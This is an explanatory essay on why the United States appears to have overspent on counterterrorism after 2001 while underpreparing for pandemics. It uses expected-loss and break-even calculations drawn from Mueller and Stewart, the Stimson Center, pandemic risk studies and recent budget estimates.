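# Why states overspend on terrorism yet underprepare for pandemics

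## Two threats and two responses since 2001

Terrorism and pandemics both require governments to spend money before they know when, or whether, harm will come. Since 2001 the United States has handled the two threats very differently. It responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with new agencies, new laws and two wars, and kept most of the domestic measures in place for the next quarter of a century. Over the same period it declared pandemics a threat to national security and repeatedly wrote plans for them, but much of the money came after an outbreak and dwindled once the alarm had passed. The country was unprepared when COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

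### What the United States built after the attacks

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist militant network, hijacked four airliners and flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people that day, more than 400 of them first responders (Laperruque, 2026, *Expert Views on Privacy and Civil Liberties 25 Years After September 11*).

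The United States first gave investigators new powers. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law on 26 October 2001, forty-five days after the attacks, amended twelve major federal laws that had limited investigations, including those on wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance, according to *PATRIOT Act*, an overview by the privacy group EPIC. Congress then changed aviation security. Private contractors paid by the airlines had previously screened passengers, who could carry small knives and box cutters aboard. A law of 19 November 2001 gave the screening to federal officials, required them to check every piece of hold baggage, put more armed marshals on flights and reinforced cockpit doors, according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *Aviation and Transportation Security Act*. It also created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to run the system.

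The largest piece was a new Department of Homeland Security. President George W. Bush appointed a White House homeland security director eleven days after the attacks, Congress passed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002, and the department opened on 1 March 2003, according to the chronology in the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Homeland Security Act of 2002*. The department absorbed 22 agencies and offices and about 200,000 employees, a figure from Federal News Network's *Transforming homeland security*. It was the largest reorganisation of the federal government since 1947. Abroad, the United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 and Iraq in March 2003.

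Much of this has lasted. In *How 9/11 Changed the Way America Surveils its Citizens*, Watford (2026) writes that the joint task forces and "fusion centers", in which federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence, are still in place after twenty-five years and are now part of a much larger system of cameras, licence plate readers and commercial data. Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimated in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that the increase in domestic security spending, excluding the wars, came to more than a trillion dollars over the first decade.

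### Pandemic preparedness in the same years

The US federal government issued its first pandemic plan in 1978, long before the war on terrorism. In *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, Iskander, Strikas and colleagues (2013) describe how planning continued slowly through committees and pilot schemes until the end of the century. The attacks of 2001 made public health preparedness a federal priority, but the focus at first was on the deliberate release of biological agents. After someone mailed letters containing anthrax that autumn, every state received emergency money to prepare for bioterrorism, and initially none could spend it on pandemic planning.

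Two outbreaks changed that. In 2003 a new coronavirus caused severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which killed 774 people in nearly thirty countries, and a bird flu virus, H5N1, reappeared in humans and killed about 60 percent of those with a known infection. By 2005 senior officials feared that H5N1 was about to spread from person to person. The White House published a national strategy that November. In 2006 Congress passed a preparedness act, and the government set up an authority to develop and buy vaccines and drugs. State health departments eventually received $550 million for pandemic influenza, and the government began to buy enough antiviral medicine for a quarter of the population for the national stockpile. When an influenza pandemic came in 2009, the planning directly affected the response, according to Iskander and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Centers for Disease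 Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

The pattern repeated with Ebola. An epidemic in West Africa prompted more than $1 billion in funding over five years for an international programme to detect and contain outbreaks, but attention then faded. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, found in 2020 that budget requests for pandemic preparedness aid had fallen back to pre-2014 levels. In May 2018 the White House had merged its directorate for global health security into another office, losing staff and expertise.

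From January to August 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, tourists returning from China carry a new influenza virus that kills 586,000 Americans. The exercise exposed confusion over who was in charge and who would pay. Think Global Health, a health policy website, called this "a damning conclusion after twenty years of effort". Within months COVID-19 began to spread. By March 2021 it had killed more than 545,000 people in the United States, about 180 times the toll of 11 September, and the count was still rising. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a preparedness plan that likened biological threats to terrorism and called for an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, as Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2024) recounts.

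Britain, an ally in both wars, was no better prepared. When COVID-19 arrived, its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. The government had never properly tested it, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) judged it outdated.

### The puzzle

People who write about disasters often complain that governments will pay almost anything for a cure and almost nothing for prevention, while those who write about counterterrorism often complain that governments spend absurd sums on preventing attacks that seldom come. *Terrorist baby down the well*, a short online essay, points out that these two common views conflict. Each has a satisfying explanation in terms of human bias and bureaucratic self-interest, but the essay raises the concern that we would have found equally satisfying explanations if the opposite had happened.

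A cause that applies equally to both threats cannot explain why governments treat them differently. Short-termism, for instance, explains why governments neglect vaccine stockpiles, but it should lead them to neglect airport security too.

One reader who commented on the essay argued that the public never saw the war on terrorism as prevention. Politicians presented it as a disaster already under way, so it received the kind of generous funding that societies give to cures. This is partly right, since the screeners and the department did come after an attack. But SARS, bird flu and Ebola also prompted new spending, which then declined while the airport screeners stayed. The argument doesn't explain why terrorism was treated as an emergency for twenty-five years while the other emergencies ended.

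A second explanation, that counterterrorism spending left too little money for pandemic preparedness, is hard to believe. KFF Health News' 2021 analysis, *How the US Invested in the War on Terrorism*, makes this argument and quotes Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC: "There's only so much money". But by the analysis's own figures, federal funds for state and local health preparedness fell by $265 million, from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019. The TSA alone costs nearly $8 billion a year, about thirty times that drop. Congress chose not to make up the drop, though a small cut elsewhere would have covered it.

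### Expected loss and the next dollar

Both complaints rest on a judgement about the right amount of prevention, which requires a measure. The usual one is expected annual loss, which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses to rate American communities. FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* defines it as the average economic loss from natural hazards each year. FEMA calculates it by multiplying the value of what is exposed to a hazard by how often the hazard strikes and by the share that past events have destroyed. For threats with less historical data, it is enough to multiply the probability of an event in a year by the harm it would do.

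A hypothetical country faces two threats. Each year it has a 50 percent chance of a terrorist attack that would do $400 million of harm, counting lives as well as property, for an expected annual loss of $200 million. It also has a 1 percent chance of an epidemic that would do $500 billion of harm, for an expected annual loss of $5 billion. The epidemic threat is 25 times greater, even though it does no harm in 99 years out of 100.

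The country already pays for some guards. Without them, the chance of an attack would be 90 percent. The country is now considering more guards and a vaccine factory that would be kept ready for an epidemic.

| Measure | Cost per year | Effect | Expected loss averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing guards | $50 million | Chance of an attack falls from 90% to 50% | $160 million |
| More guards | $100 million | Chance of an attack falls from 50% to 40% | $40 million |
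| A vaccine factory on standby | $100 million | Harm from an epidemic falls by a tenth | $500 million |

All three measures are preparedness, meaning what a government buys before an event to prevent it or limit its harm. Response and relief come afterwards and include the more than $5 trillion in aid that Congress approved during COVID-19. Overreaction is spending or acting against a threat beyond the point where the last dollar reduces expected loss by a dollar. Hiring the extra guards would be overreaction because they cost $100 million and reduce expected loss by only $40 million. Neglect is failing to take measures that would reduce expected loss by more than they cost, such as building the factory.

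The guards example shows why it matters more what the last dollar buys than what the whole programme achieves. The old and new guards together would cost $150 million and avert $200 million in losses, so the programme would look worthwhile even though two-thirds of its budget went on guards who cost more than the losses they averted. Asking whether the country is safer settles little for the same reason. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart point out that even a single guard at one building makes a country safer, and that the question is whether the gain is worth the money. The costs also extend beyond the budget. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* includes some 2,300 extra deaths on American roads by the end of 2003, among people whom fear and airport queues had deterred from flying.

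Public arguments usually rely on a simpler comparison of death tolls. The Center for Global Development's *Does Focus Follow Money in National Security?* discusses Masood Ahmed's 2021 question of whether the response to COVID-19 would have been the same if terrorists had killed as many people as the virus had by then, some 600,000 in the United States and 4 million worldwide. It almost certainly would not have been, but the comparison does not by itself show that money was misspent. If the vaccine factory would cut the harm of an epidemic by only a hundredth of one percent, it would avert $500,000 a year for its $100 million, and the country would be right not to build it, however many people epidemics kill. The Center's post makes a better argument about what additional spending achieves, which is that vaccines demonstrably reduce the threat from a virus, while the effect of the post-2001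 invasions on American security is unclear at best.

Death tolls also mislead because they record what happened with the defences in place. A low toll could result from excellent defences or from there being few attackers to stop, and one cannot tell which from the toll alone. Federal News Network notes that supporters of the Department of Homeland Security have cited the lack of another attack on American soil as proof that the department worked.

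Tail risk is the part of a threat's expected loss that comes from very rare, very large events. In the invented country, the whole loss from epidemics is tail risk, and a minister who looked back over the past thirty years would probably find no sign of it. Terrorism also carries tail risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack with a nuclear weapon that would do $1 trillion of harm adds $100 million to the expected annual loss from terrorism, raising it by half, even though no one has died in such an attack. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the British inquiry, conceded that preparing for a pandemic means paying for something that "may never happen" (ITV News, *Government 'failed citizens', says public inquiry*, 2024).

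The larger the harm, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify spending on prevention. Another reader of *Terrorist baby down the well* gave the rule that a measure is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the event by at least its cost divided by the harm. Spending $100 million a year would therefore have to lower the annual chance of the $500 billion epidemic by at least 0.02 percentage points, but that of the $400 million attack by at least 25. We need evidence to judge whether real measures achieve such reductions, and for the rarest events that evidence is poor.

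### Four features of a threat

If governments do overreact to terrorism and neglect pandemics, something about the two threats must lead governments to treat them differently. Four features are the main candidates. A threat has a human adversary when a person or group intends the harm and can adapt to defences. Dread is psychologists' term for the quality shared by threats that people feel to be uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Salience is how readily a threat comes to mind for voters and officials, usually because of a recent and vivid event. Attributability is how easily people can trace a harm, or its absence, to an actor they can blame or credit. One can look for the same four features in a threat with no track record, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence.

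Most of the evidence is American, and the United States may be an unusual case because al-Qaeda attacked it in 2001. States with different experiences have behaved differently. South Korea had an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, also caused by a coronavirus, in 2015. It confirmed its first case of COVID-19 within a day of the United States, but had a surveillance system ready and tested three times as many people per capita as the United States in the early months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations task force.

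## Whether the United States overspent on counterterrorism

Estimates of US counterterrorism spending since 2001 range from about $1 trillion to $8 trillion. Most of the gap comes from what each estimate counts, above all whether it includes the wars.

### What the totals include

Mueller and Stewart, a political scientist and a civil engineer, gave the lowest estimate, $1.1 trillion for the first decade of extra domestic security, excluding the wars. Governments and companies spent $690 billion of that, just over half on federal homeland security and the rest on intelligence, state and local security, and private security. The other $417 billion is the estimated cost to everyone else: $100 billion for time lost in airport queues, $40 billion in terrorism insurance premiums, $32 billion for road deaths, and $245 billion in lost output and consumer welfare.

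The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, estimated in *Counterterrorism Spending* (2018) that the United States spent $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism from 2002 to 2017. War spending by the Defense Department made up 60 percent of the total, homeland security 35 percent, and diplomacy and foreign aid the rest. Annual spending rose from $16 billion before the attacks to $260 billion in 2008, at the height of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and was still $175 billion in 2017. The study group, which included Mueller, warned that the estimate could be too high or too low. It omits most classified spending and everything that states and cities paid. But it includes ordinary military costs that Congress and the White House had relabelled as war spending to get around budget caps, and each agency decided for itself which of its programmes counted as homeland security.

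The $8 trillion estimate comes from the Costs of War project at Brown University. The project's *U.S. Federal Budget* lists the main parts: $2.3 trillion for military operations, about $900 billion added to the Pentagon's regular budget, more than $1 trillion in interest, over $1.1 trillion for homeland security, and nearly $2.2 trillion for veterans' care, most of which the government has yet to pay. The project repeated the total in *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026). The estimate is the fullest account of what the wars cost the budget, but it depends on a guess at how large the Pentagon's budget would have been without them.

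City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, published a recount in 2025 dollars for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Its baseline is what homeland security spending would have been without the attacks, assuming growth of 3 percent a year. The excess over that baseline totals nearly $1 trillion by 2017 and about $1.4 trillion by 2025. The figures for the later years are extrapolated because the White House budget office stopped publishing the data. The wars add $1.2 trillion for Afghanistan and $1.2 trillion for Iraq and Syria.

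All four tallies put domestic security spending at about $1 trillion, so the dispute over the total is mostly about war spending.

### What counterterrorism covers now

The Department of Homeland Security had about $31 billion in its first full year, and the Trump administration has asked for $118 billion for 2027, according to The Center Square's *25 years after 9/11* (2026). USAFacts, which compiles government statistics, puts the department's spending in fiscal year 2025 at $115.3 billion. Most of the department's money goes to borders, immigration, customs, cybersecurity and disasters, so this growth should not be read as counterterrorism spending. Amy Pate, who directs a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, told The Center Square that the department is now largely not a terrorism-prevention agency. In 2025 it cancelled $18.5 million in grants for preventing terrorism.

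The government has also broadened what it calls "counterterrorism". The strategy that President Trump approved in May 2026 gives the highest priority to eliminating drug cartels, according to NPR's *Trump's counterterrorism strategy makes targeting drug cartels the top priority*. The other two main threats it names are Islamist groups and violent left-wing extremists, according to PBS. Savell (2026) writes in *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11* that the administration has also used counterterrorism to justify air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific and the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Costs of War, which Savell directs, estimates that those operations cost at least $4.7 billion between August 2025 and March 2026.

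Immigration enforcement has also drawn on counterterrorism resources. Just Security's *How the United States Is Undoing the Post-9/11 Security Architecture*, a 2025 article by a former New York firefighter who later ran an intelligence centre in Washington, objects that the FBI has moved counterterrorism specialists to deportation work and that cartels are treated as terrorists even though they kill for profit, not for a cause. Any counterterrorism total for 2025 or 2026 would therefore mix several different policies. The case for overspending has to rest on figures from earlier years, when the money was still mainly meant to stop attacks.

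### The break-even sum

Nobody knows how many attacks the extra security prevented. Mueller and Stewart got round this with break-even analysis, which works out how many events a measure would have to prevent to repay its cost. The benefit of a security measure is the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed each year, multiplied by the loss from each attack and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and rearranging gives:

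Required attacks per year = added cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

They put the added cost at $75 billion a year, the amount by which spending in 2009 exceeded its 2001 level after inflation. Of that, $50 billion was for federal homeland security, $15 billion was for intelligence, and $10 billion was spent by states and cities. They left out private spending, airport delays and the wars.

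They assumed a loss of $100 million, a generous figure for a small attack such as the one attempted in May 2010, when a car bomb in New York's Times Square failed to explode. Most successful attacks by Islamist extremists outside war zones had done less than $1 million in property damage and killed few people, implying combined losses in the tens of millions of dollars.

Mueller and Stewart assumed that the defences in place before 2001 and a more watchful public removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent. These figures are not measurements, and they were meant to favour the spending. Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism for the New York police, had written that the most important successes since 2001 came from capabilities the country already had.

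With these inputs, $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) gives 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. The result hardly depends on the 45 percent, since it would still be 1,500 if the new spending had removed all of the remaining risk.

Mueller and Stewart describe the 1,667 as the number of attacks that the new spending would have to stop, which overstates it. On their own assumptions, the older defences and the public would already stop half of the 1,667. The new spending would stop 45 percent, or 750, and the remainder would succeed. The same correction applies to larger attacks:

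| Kind of attack | Loss per attack | Required attacks, with no defences at all | Attacks the new spending must itself stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Square car bomb | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| London transport bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | One every 14 months | One every 2 years and 8 months |
| Nuclear bomb in central Manhattan | $5 trillion | One every 30 years | One every 67 years |

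The correction cuts the required number of car bombs by more than half, to 750 a year, but does not change the conclusion, because that is still about two a day. For attacks on the scale of 2001, the calculation gives 0.83 a year, which Mueller and Stewart round to one. No other terrorist attack has come close to that scale. In *Are we overspending on stopping terrorism?*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) put the requirement at more than one car bomb a day in a crowded place, which is lower than their first estimate but of the same order of magnitude.

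### Cockpit doors, air marshals and road deaths

The calculation covers the whole increase in spending, and some of the measures within it may have been good value. Mueller and Stewart accept this, saying that hardened cockpit doors may well be worth their cost, while armed air marshals decidedly are not. In a 2008 study of aviation security, they estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved and the marshals $180 million. A door costs little to run and protects every flight of the plane it is fitted to, whereas a marshal needs a salary and a seat and can protect only one flight at a time. Marshals also have less left to prevent once the doors are locked and the passengers are ready to fight back. Passengers and crew overcame the men who tried to blow up airliners with explosives in a shoe in 2001 and in underwear in 2009.

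The Department of Homeland Security made few comparisons of costs and benefits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called for a cost-benefit analysis of full-body scanners, which would cost $1.2 billion a year, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone had done one. When the same office asked for a study of the plan to scan every shipping container bound for the United States, the department agreed that a study would be useful but said it would burden the agency's resources. A National Research Council committee spent nearly two years reviewing the department's methods and concluded in 2010 that most of its risk analyses deserved little confidence, except those for natural disasters. This doesn't prove that any given programme was wasteful, but it does mean that the government had no reliable way to tell which programmes were worth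 their cost.

Security measures can also increase road deaths if they lead travellers to drive instead of fly, because driving is far more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks because they drove instead of flying. Mueller and Stewart's figure of 2,300 is higher partly because it covers a longer period. Such estimates compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years, so they may include deaths with other causes.

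Fear would have kept many people from flying for a while regardless of what the government spent, so the attacks were mostly responsible for the road deaths among those who drove instead. But Mueller and Stewart cite a 2007 study that attributed at least 500 more road deaths a year to the added delay and cost of airport security, which led people to drive on short trips. If that is right, the new screening had to save at least 500 lives a year to offset those deaths. According to the Stimson Center, jihadists killed about 100 people in the United States between the 2001 attacks and 2018, or six a year. The figure of 500 is one study's estimate from the new system's early years, and travellers may have grown used to the queues since.

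### Whether attacks were few because the spending worked

Defenders of the spending can answer that it kept deaths down to six a year. Just Security takes this view of the post-2001 system as a whole, and credits it with safer airports and better intelligence sharing.

The break-even calculation already assumes that old and new defences together stopped 95 percent of the harm. On that assumption, the six deaths a year are the 5 percent that were not prevented. Without any defences there would have been 120 deaths a year, and the new spending prevented 45 percent of them, or 54. At $75 billion a year, the new spending cost about $1.4 billion for each life saved.

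The spending was justified only if it prevented terrorism on a much larger scale. Mueller and Stewart calculate that American deaths from terrorism would have to rise thirty-five-fold, to more than 3,000 a year, before the risk to an individual reached 1 in 100,000, the level regulators usually begin to consider unacceptable. They add that the plots exposed in the United States between 2001 and 2011 would have killed far fewer people than that even if all had succeeded.

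The argument from exposed plots is weaker than it looks because it leaves out attacks that security deterred before anyone began planning them. Death tolls from other countries are more useful evidence. Outside war zones, Muslim extremists killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide in the years after 2001, including in countries that spent much less on security than the United States. If strong defences were preventing thousands of deaths a year, one would expect more deaths in places with weaker defences.

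American intelligence work and the war in Afghanistan may have reduced attacks abroad as well as at home. After 2001 the United States and its allies drove al-Qaeda from its base in Afghanistan and captured or killed many of its leading members. This supports the spending on intelligence and the first months of the war more than it supports the spending on guards at buildings in Ohio.

### The rare, very large attack

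Past deaths are also a poor guide to tail risk. In a 2013 paper, the statisticians Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used the worldwide record of attacks since 1968 to estimate the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 11 September over that period. They put it at between 11 and 35 percent, which is too high for analysts to leave the attack out of their averages as a freak event.

Their estimate is still well below the probability at which the spending would break even. Spread over the forty years of data, 11 to 35 percent is roughly 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year. With the pre-2001 defences in place, the new spending would break even only if such an attack were due about every two years and five months, which by simple division is a chance of over 40 percent a year. Even if every such attack in the world struck the United States, the higher annual figure would be about forty times too low.

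The risk of a nuclear attack could change this result. In Mueller and Stewart's table, a bomb that did $5 trillion of damage would justify the new spending if the chance of such an attack, without defences, were 3.3 percent a year. At 1 percent, the $75 billion in new spending would avert only $22.5 billion in expected losses. Few people would put the chance as high as 3.3 percent, but the historical record can't rule it out, because even at that rate there would be a 43 percent chance of going twenty-five years without an attack.

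Insurance prices do not settle whether the United States overspent, either. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a property worth $303 million was $9,541, which implies a yearly chance of loss below 1 in 30,000. Mueller and Stewart take this as a sign that firms with their own money at stake thought the risk was tiny. But insurers had returned to the market only after the federal government agreed to share the largest losses, so their prices are a poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe.

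The better reply, from Mueller and Stewart, is that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is dangerously likely should spend on preventing nuclear terrorism, and most homeland security money went elsewhere. The Stimson Center found that two-thirds of the Department of Homeland Security's share went on aviation and border security, some of which may help to catch smuggled nuclear material. The Defense Department spent $232 billion on homeland security, four-fifths of it on protecting critical infrastructure such as its own bases. The health department, which worked mainly on defence against catastrophic threats and emergency preparedness, received $71 billion, or 7 percent of the homeland security total.

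The same applies to a biological attack, which could do more harm than a single nuclear bomb. A pathogen that killed a million Americans would cost $6.5 trillion at the usual value of $6.5 million a life, before any damage to the economy. Screening passengers for knives would not stop it. Tail risk was a good reason to spend more on vaccines and on securing nuclear material, but it does little to justify the way the United States spent its money.

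### What a life is worth, and what the data can show

The usual value of a statistical life, $6.5 million, comes mostly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, suggest that the value for terrorism deaths may be up to double that, because people may dread terrorism more than workplace risks and see it as more ambiguous and less under their control.

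Doubling the value placed on a life strengthens the case for the spending only a little. At $13 million a life, $75 billion a year would have to save nearly 5,800 lives a year to pay for itself in lives alone, about twice the number killed on 11 September. At the usual value, the deaths account for only about $20 billion of the $200 billion lost in those attacks. Doubling the $20 billion would raise the total loss to $220 billion and lower the break-even rate from 0.83 attacks a year to 0.76.

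About six years after the attacks, the economist Kip Viscusi declined to say in an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond whether the domestic response had been excessive. Viscusi was known for valuing risks to life and for exposing regulations that cost far more than they were worth. He said that estimates of the chance of an attack and of the likely deaths were "all over the map", which made it hard to say how much to spend. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a blog post, *Viscusi on Risk Analysis of Terrorism*, that a century of experience had shown terrorism to be a very small problem.

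Both had a point, and break-even analysis shows where each applies. It requires only a judgment about whether the probability of an attack could plausibly reach a certain level, not knowledge of the probability itself. Even with thin data, one can be confident that the United States did not face 1,667 car bombs a year, but less confident that the chance of a nuclear attack was below 3.3 percent.

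Viscusi later sent Caplan a personal estimate of deaths from domestic terrorism in the coming year, which Caplan published in *Viscusi Speaks*. The median was zero and the mean 50, because most years would bring no deaths and a very few would bring a great many. Caplan concluded that the country was spending more than a billion dollars for each life saved. That does not follow, because the 50 are people whom the defences would fail to save. If they are the 5 percent of potential deaths that the defences would not prevent on Mueller and Stewart's assumptions, the new spending was saving 450 other people, at about $167 million each. That is still about thirteen times the doubled value of a life.

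### How much of the charge survives

Most of the increase in US domestic security spending was excessive, though the first few years are easier to justify than those that followed. In 2002 American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country, and officials expected dozens of further attacks. A government that believed this had reason to spend before weighing the costs and benefits. By 2005 the FBI had reported that, after years of well-funded searching, it could not find a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the United States. Yet federal homeland security spending rose from $54 billion that year to $74 billion in 2009, according to the Stimson Center. This was overreaction in the strict sense, because later dollars bought less and less protection against a threat that had turned out smaller than expected.

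Even if the United States overspent on counterterrorism, it doesn't follow that every programme was wasteful or that the country should have returned to its 2001 level of security. Reinforced cockpit doors were probably worth having. Much of the intelligence work may have been too, but no one outside government has the data to compare its costs and benefits.

The wars need a separate judgement because Mueller and Stewart left them out. The United States spent about $1.8 trillion over sixteen years on the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria and on other operations, according to the Stimson Center. That spending would have had to prevent nine attacks on the scale of 11 September to pay for itself. The early campaign in Afghanistan struck directly at the group responsible for 11 September and might have been worth its own cost. The Iraq war is much harder to defend as counterterrorism, because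 the government's main stated reason for the invasion was weapons of mass destruction. The $1.8 trillion also excludes the deaths from the fighting, which Costs of War estimates at 905,000 to 940,000 by 2023.

City Journal still denies that the United States overreacted. It argues that restraint would have signalled weakness and invited further attacks, and that no country could have held back after an attack of that size. Its tally is meant to show that preventing a single attack is worth trillions, but most of that total is the cost of the American response. Counting that cost as a loss would make almost any security spending look worthwhile, because the government might respond as expensively again. Mueller and Stewart find that the domestic spending would be justified if, without it, an attack that set off another war like Iraq would happen about once every thirty years. But they argue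 that restraint after an attack would avert the same loss for much less money.

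## Whether states underprepare for pandemics

The case that governments neglect pandemics depends on how much additional spending would achieve, whereas the case against counterterrorism spending rests on how little the most recently added spending achieved. The expected loss from pandemics is so large that even a measure with a small effect would repay its cost.

### Estimates from before COVID-19

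After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, an international commission estimated that pandemics could cost the world more than $6 trillion over the twenty-first century, an expected loss of more than $60 billion a year. Its report, the National Academy of Medicine's *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year, or 65 cents per person, on national health systems, research and international coordination. On these figures, this spending would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5 percent of the expected loss.

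The $60 billion is mostly lost output and excludes the value of lives lost. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) included those lives, using estimates of the value of a statistical life. They estimated the annual probability of influenza pandemics of each severity from the historical record since the 1700s and from insurance industry models. Averaged over all years, severe pandemics would kill 0.93 people per 10,000 annually and moderate ones 0.05, or 720,000 people a year in a world of about 7.35 billion. The total loss was about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of global income. Earlier studies had put lost income alone at about $80 billion, close to the commission's figure, so the $500 billion is higher mainly because it includes the value of lives lost.

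About 95 percent of those expected deaths come from severe pandemics, so nearly all of the loss is tail risk. The curve that Fan and colleagues fitted to the data shows why:

r(s) = (1 + 3ms)^(−4/3)

r(s) is the chance in any year of a pandemic that kills more than s people per 10,000, and 1/m is the long-run average of s. For very deadly pandemics, doubling s divides r(s) by only about 2.5, so the worst cases are rare but still likely enough that planners shouldn't ignore them.

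A working group set up by the World Bank cited a similar expected loss in 2017, $570 billion a year. According to the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017), the low- and middle-income countries that had worked out the cost of preparedness put it at about $1 per person per year. Yet only 37 countries had completed an outside review of their defences, and only two had used the results to draw up a costed plan.

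### What COVID-19 cost, and the chance of another

About 26 million more people died worldwide between January 2020 and May 2023 than would otherwise have died, according to *Global health 2050* (2024), the report of a commission on health investment. The report values those deaths at about $40 trillion. It also cites an early International Monetary Fund estimate that the pandemic would cost the world up to $13.8 trillion in output. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the United States alone would lose $16 trillion over ten years, just under half of it in output.

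Madhav and colleagues, whose work the report summarises, estimated the chance of a repeat by simulating tens of thousands of influenza and coronavirus pandemics. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills at least 25 million people at 2 to 3 percent, and of one that kills at least a million at more than 6 percent. In the simulations, pandemics kill a long-run average of 2.5 million people a year, about as many as HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria now kill together. That is more than three times the 2017 estimate, partly because the new one includes coronaviruses. Madhav and colleagues stress that the results are very uncertain.

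In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani et al. (2021) studied outbreaks over the past four centuries. They put the chance of experiencing a pandemic with an impact like that of COVID-19 in one's lifetime at about 38 percent, and warned that it might double in the coming decades. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* reports the study's result as a 2 percent chance each year. The two figures are inconsistent, because a 2 percent annual chance would give 78 percent over a life of 75 years, while 38 percent over the same span implies only about 0.6 percent a year. The case for more spending should be tested against the lower figure.

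### What the extra money would have to achieve

If a pandemic that would cost the United States $16 trillion has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, the expected annual loss is $320 billion. At 0.6 percent, it is $96 billion. For the world, with $54 trillion in deaths and lost output, the same two probabilities give expected annual losses of about $1.1 trillion and $320 billion.

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed $31.1 billion a year for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, according to *Global health 2050*. In July 2026, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the emergency preparedness arm of the US health department, published an estimate of what four federal agencies need to develop, buy and store vaccines, drugs and tests for health emergencies. Its *Public Health Emergency Medical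 Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) puts the total at $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, which is $33.5 billion more than the agencies would get if funding stayed flat. The whole gap falls in the last three years, averaging about $11.2 billion a year.

Break-even analysis then gives the share of the expected loss that each programme would have to avert:

| Programme | Cost per year | Expected annual loss | Share it must avert |
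|---|---|---|---|
| WHO and World Bank, worldwide, at a 2% annual chance | $31.1 billion | $1.1 trillion | 3% |
| The same, at 0.6% | $31.1 billion | $320 billion | 10% |
| US agencies' extra request, at 2% | $11.2 billion | $320 billion | 3.5% |
| The same, at 0.6% | $11.2 billion | $96 billion | 12% |

Assuming losses built up evenly over the forty months of the COVID-19 emergency, the American programme would repay its cost by ending the next such pandemic six weeks sooner at the higher probability, or just under five months sooner at the lower one. The extra domestic security spending after 2001 had to stop two car bombs a day to repay its cost.

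The calculation understates the expected loss because it leaves out smaller pandemics and assumes that worse ones would cost no more than COVID-19. But no government could prevent all of that loss. The National Academy of Medicine commission noted that most of the economic damage comes from people changing their behaviour to avoid infection. SARS, for example, killed fewer than 800 people but cost more than $40 billion. A vaccine factory would do little to reduce this damage in the first months of an outbreak, when only early detection and containment can help.

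A programme can also pass this test as a whole even if its last items are poor value, like the guards in the earlier example. The agencies that would receive the money made the estimate, and ASPR set the need "without regard to competing priorities". The request also covers nerve agents, anthrax and radiation, although about 65 percent of the five-year total is for emerging diseases and products that work against several threats. The break-even shares therefore support spending considerably more than the United States does now, but they do not show that $66.9 billion is the right total.

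The commission gave another reason to err towards too much preparedness. Spending too little risks disaster, but extra spending is not all wasted because it improves clinics and laboratories, which also help against tuberculosis and malaria. This argument is persuasive for disease surveillance and basic health care but weaker for masks and antiviral drugs, which expire.

### The money after each outbreak

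The World Bank's working group called pandemic funding a cycle of panic and neglect. In November 2005, with bird flu spreading, President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion for pandemic influenza. Congress provided $6.1 billion in two emergency bills over the next eight months, including the money for states and stockpiles. Because this was emergency funding, the programmes it started had to compete for regular funding later.

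The next surge in funding came in 2014, when Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds for Ebola. Some of that money helped to continue a United Nations programme, begun in 2005 in response to bird flu, that tracked dangerous viruses in animals. Matthew Burnett, who had worked on the programme, wrote in Newsday in 2020 that its funding ran out the year before COVID-19 spread. His former boss, Juan Lubroth, said that biologists knew a good deal about coronaviruses but that governments had not invested in watching for them.

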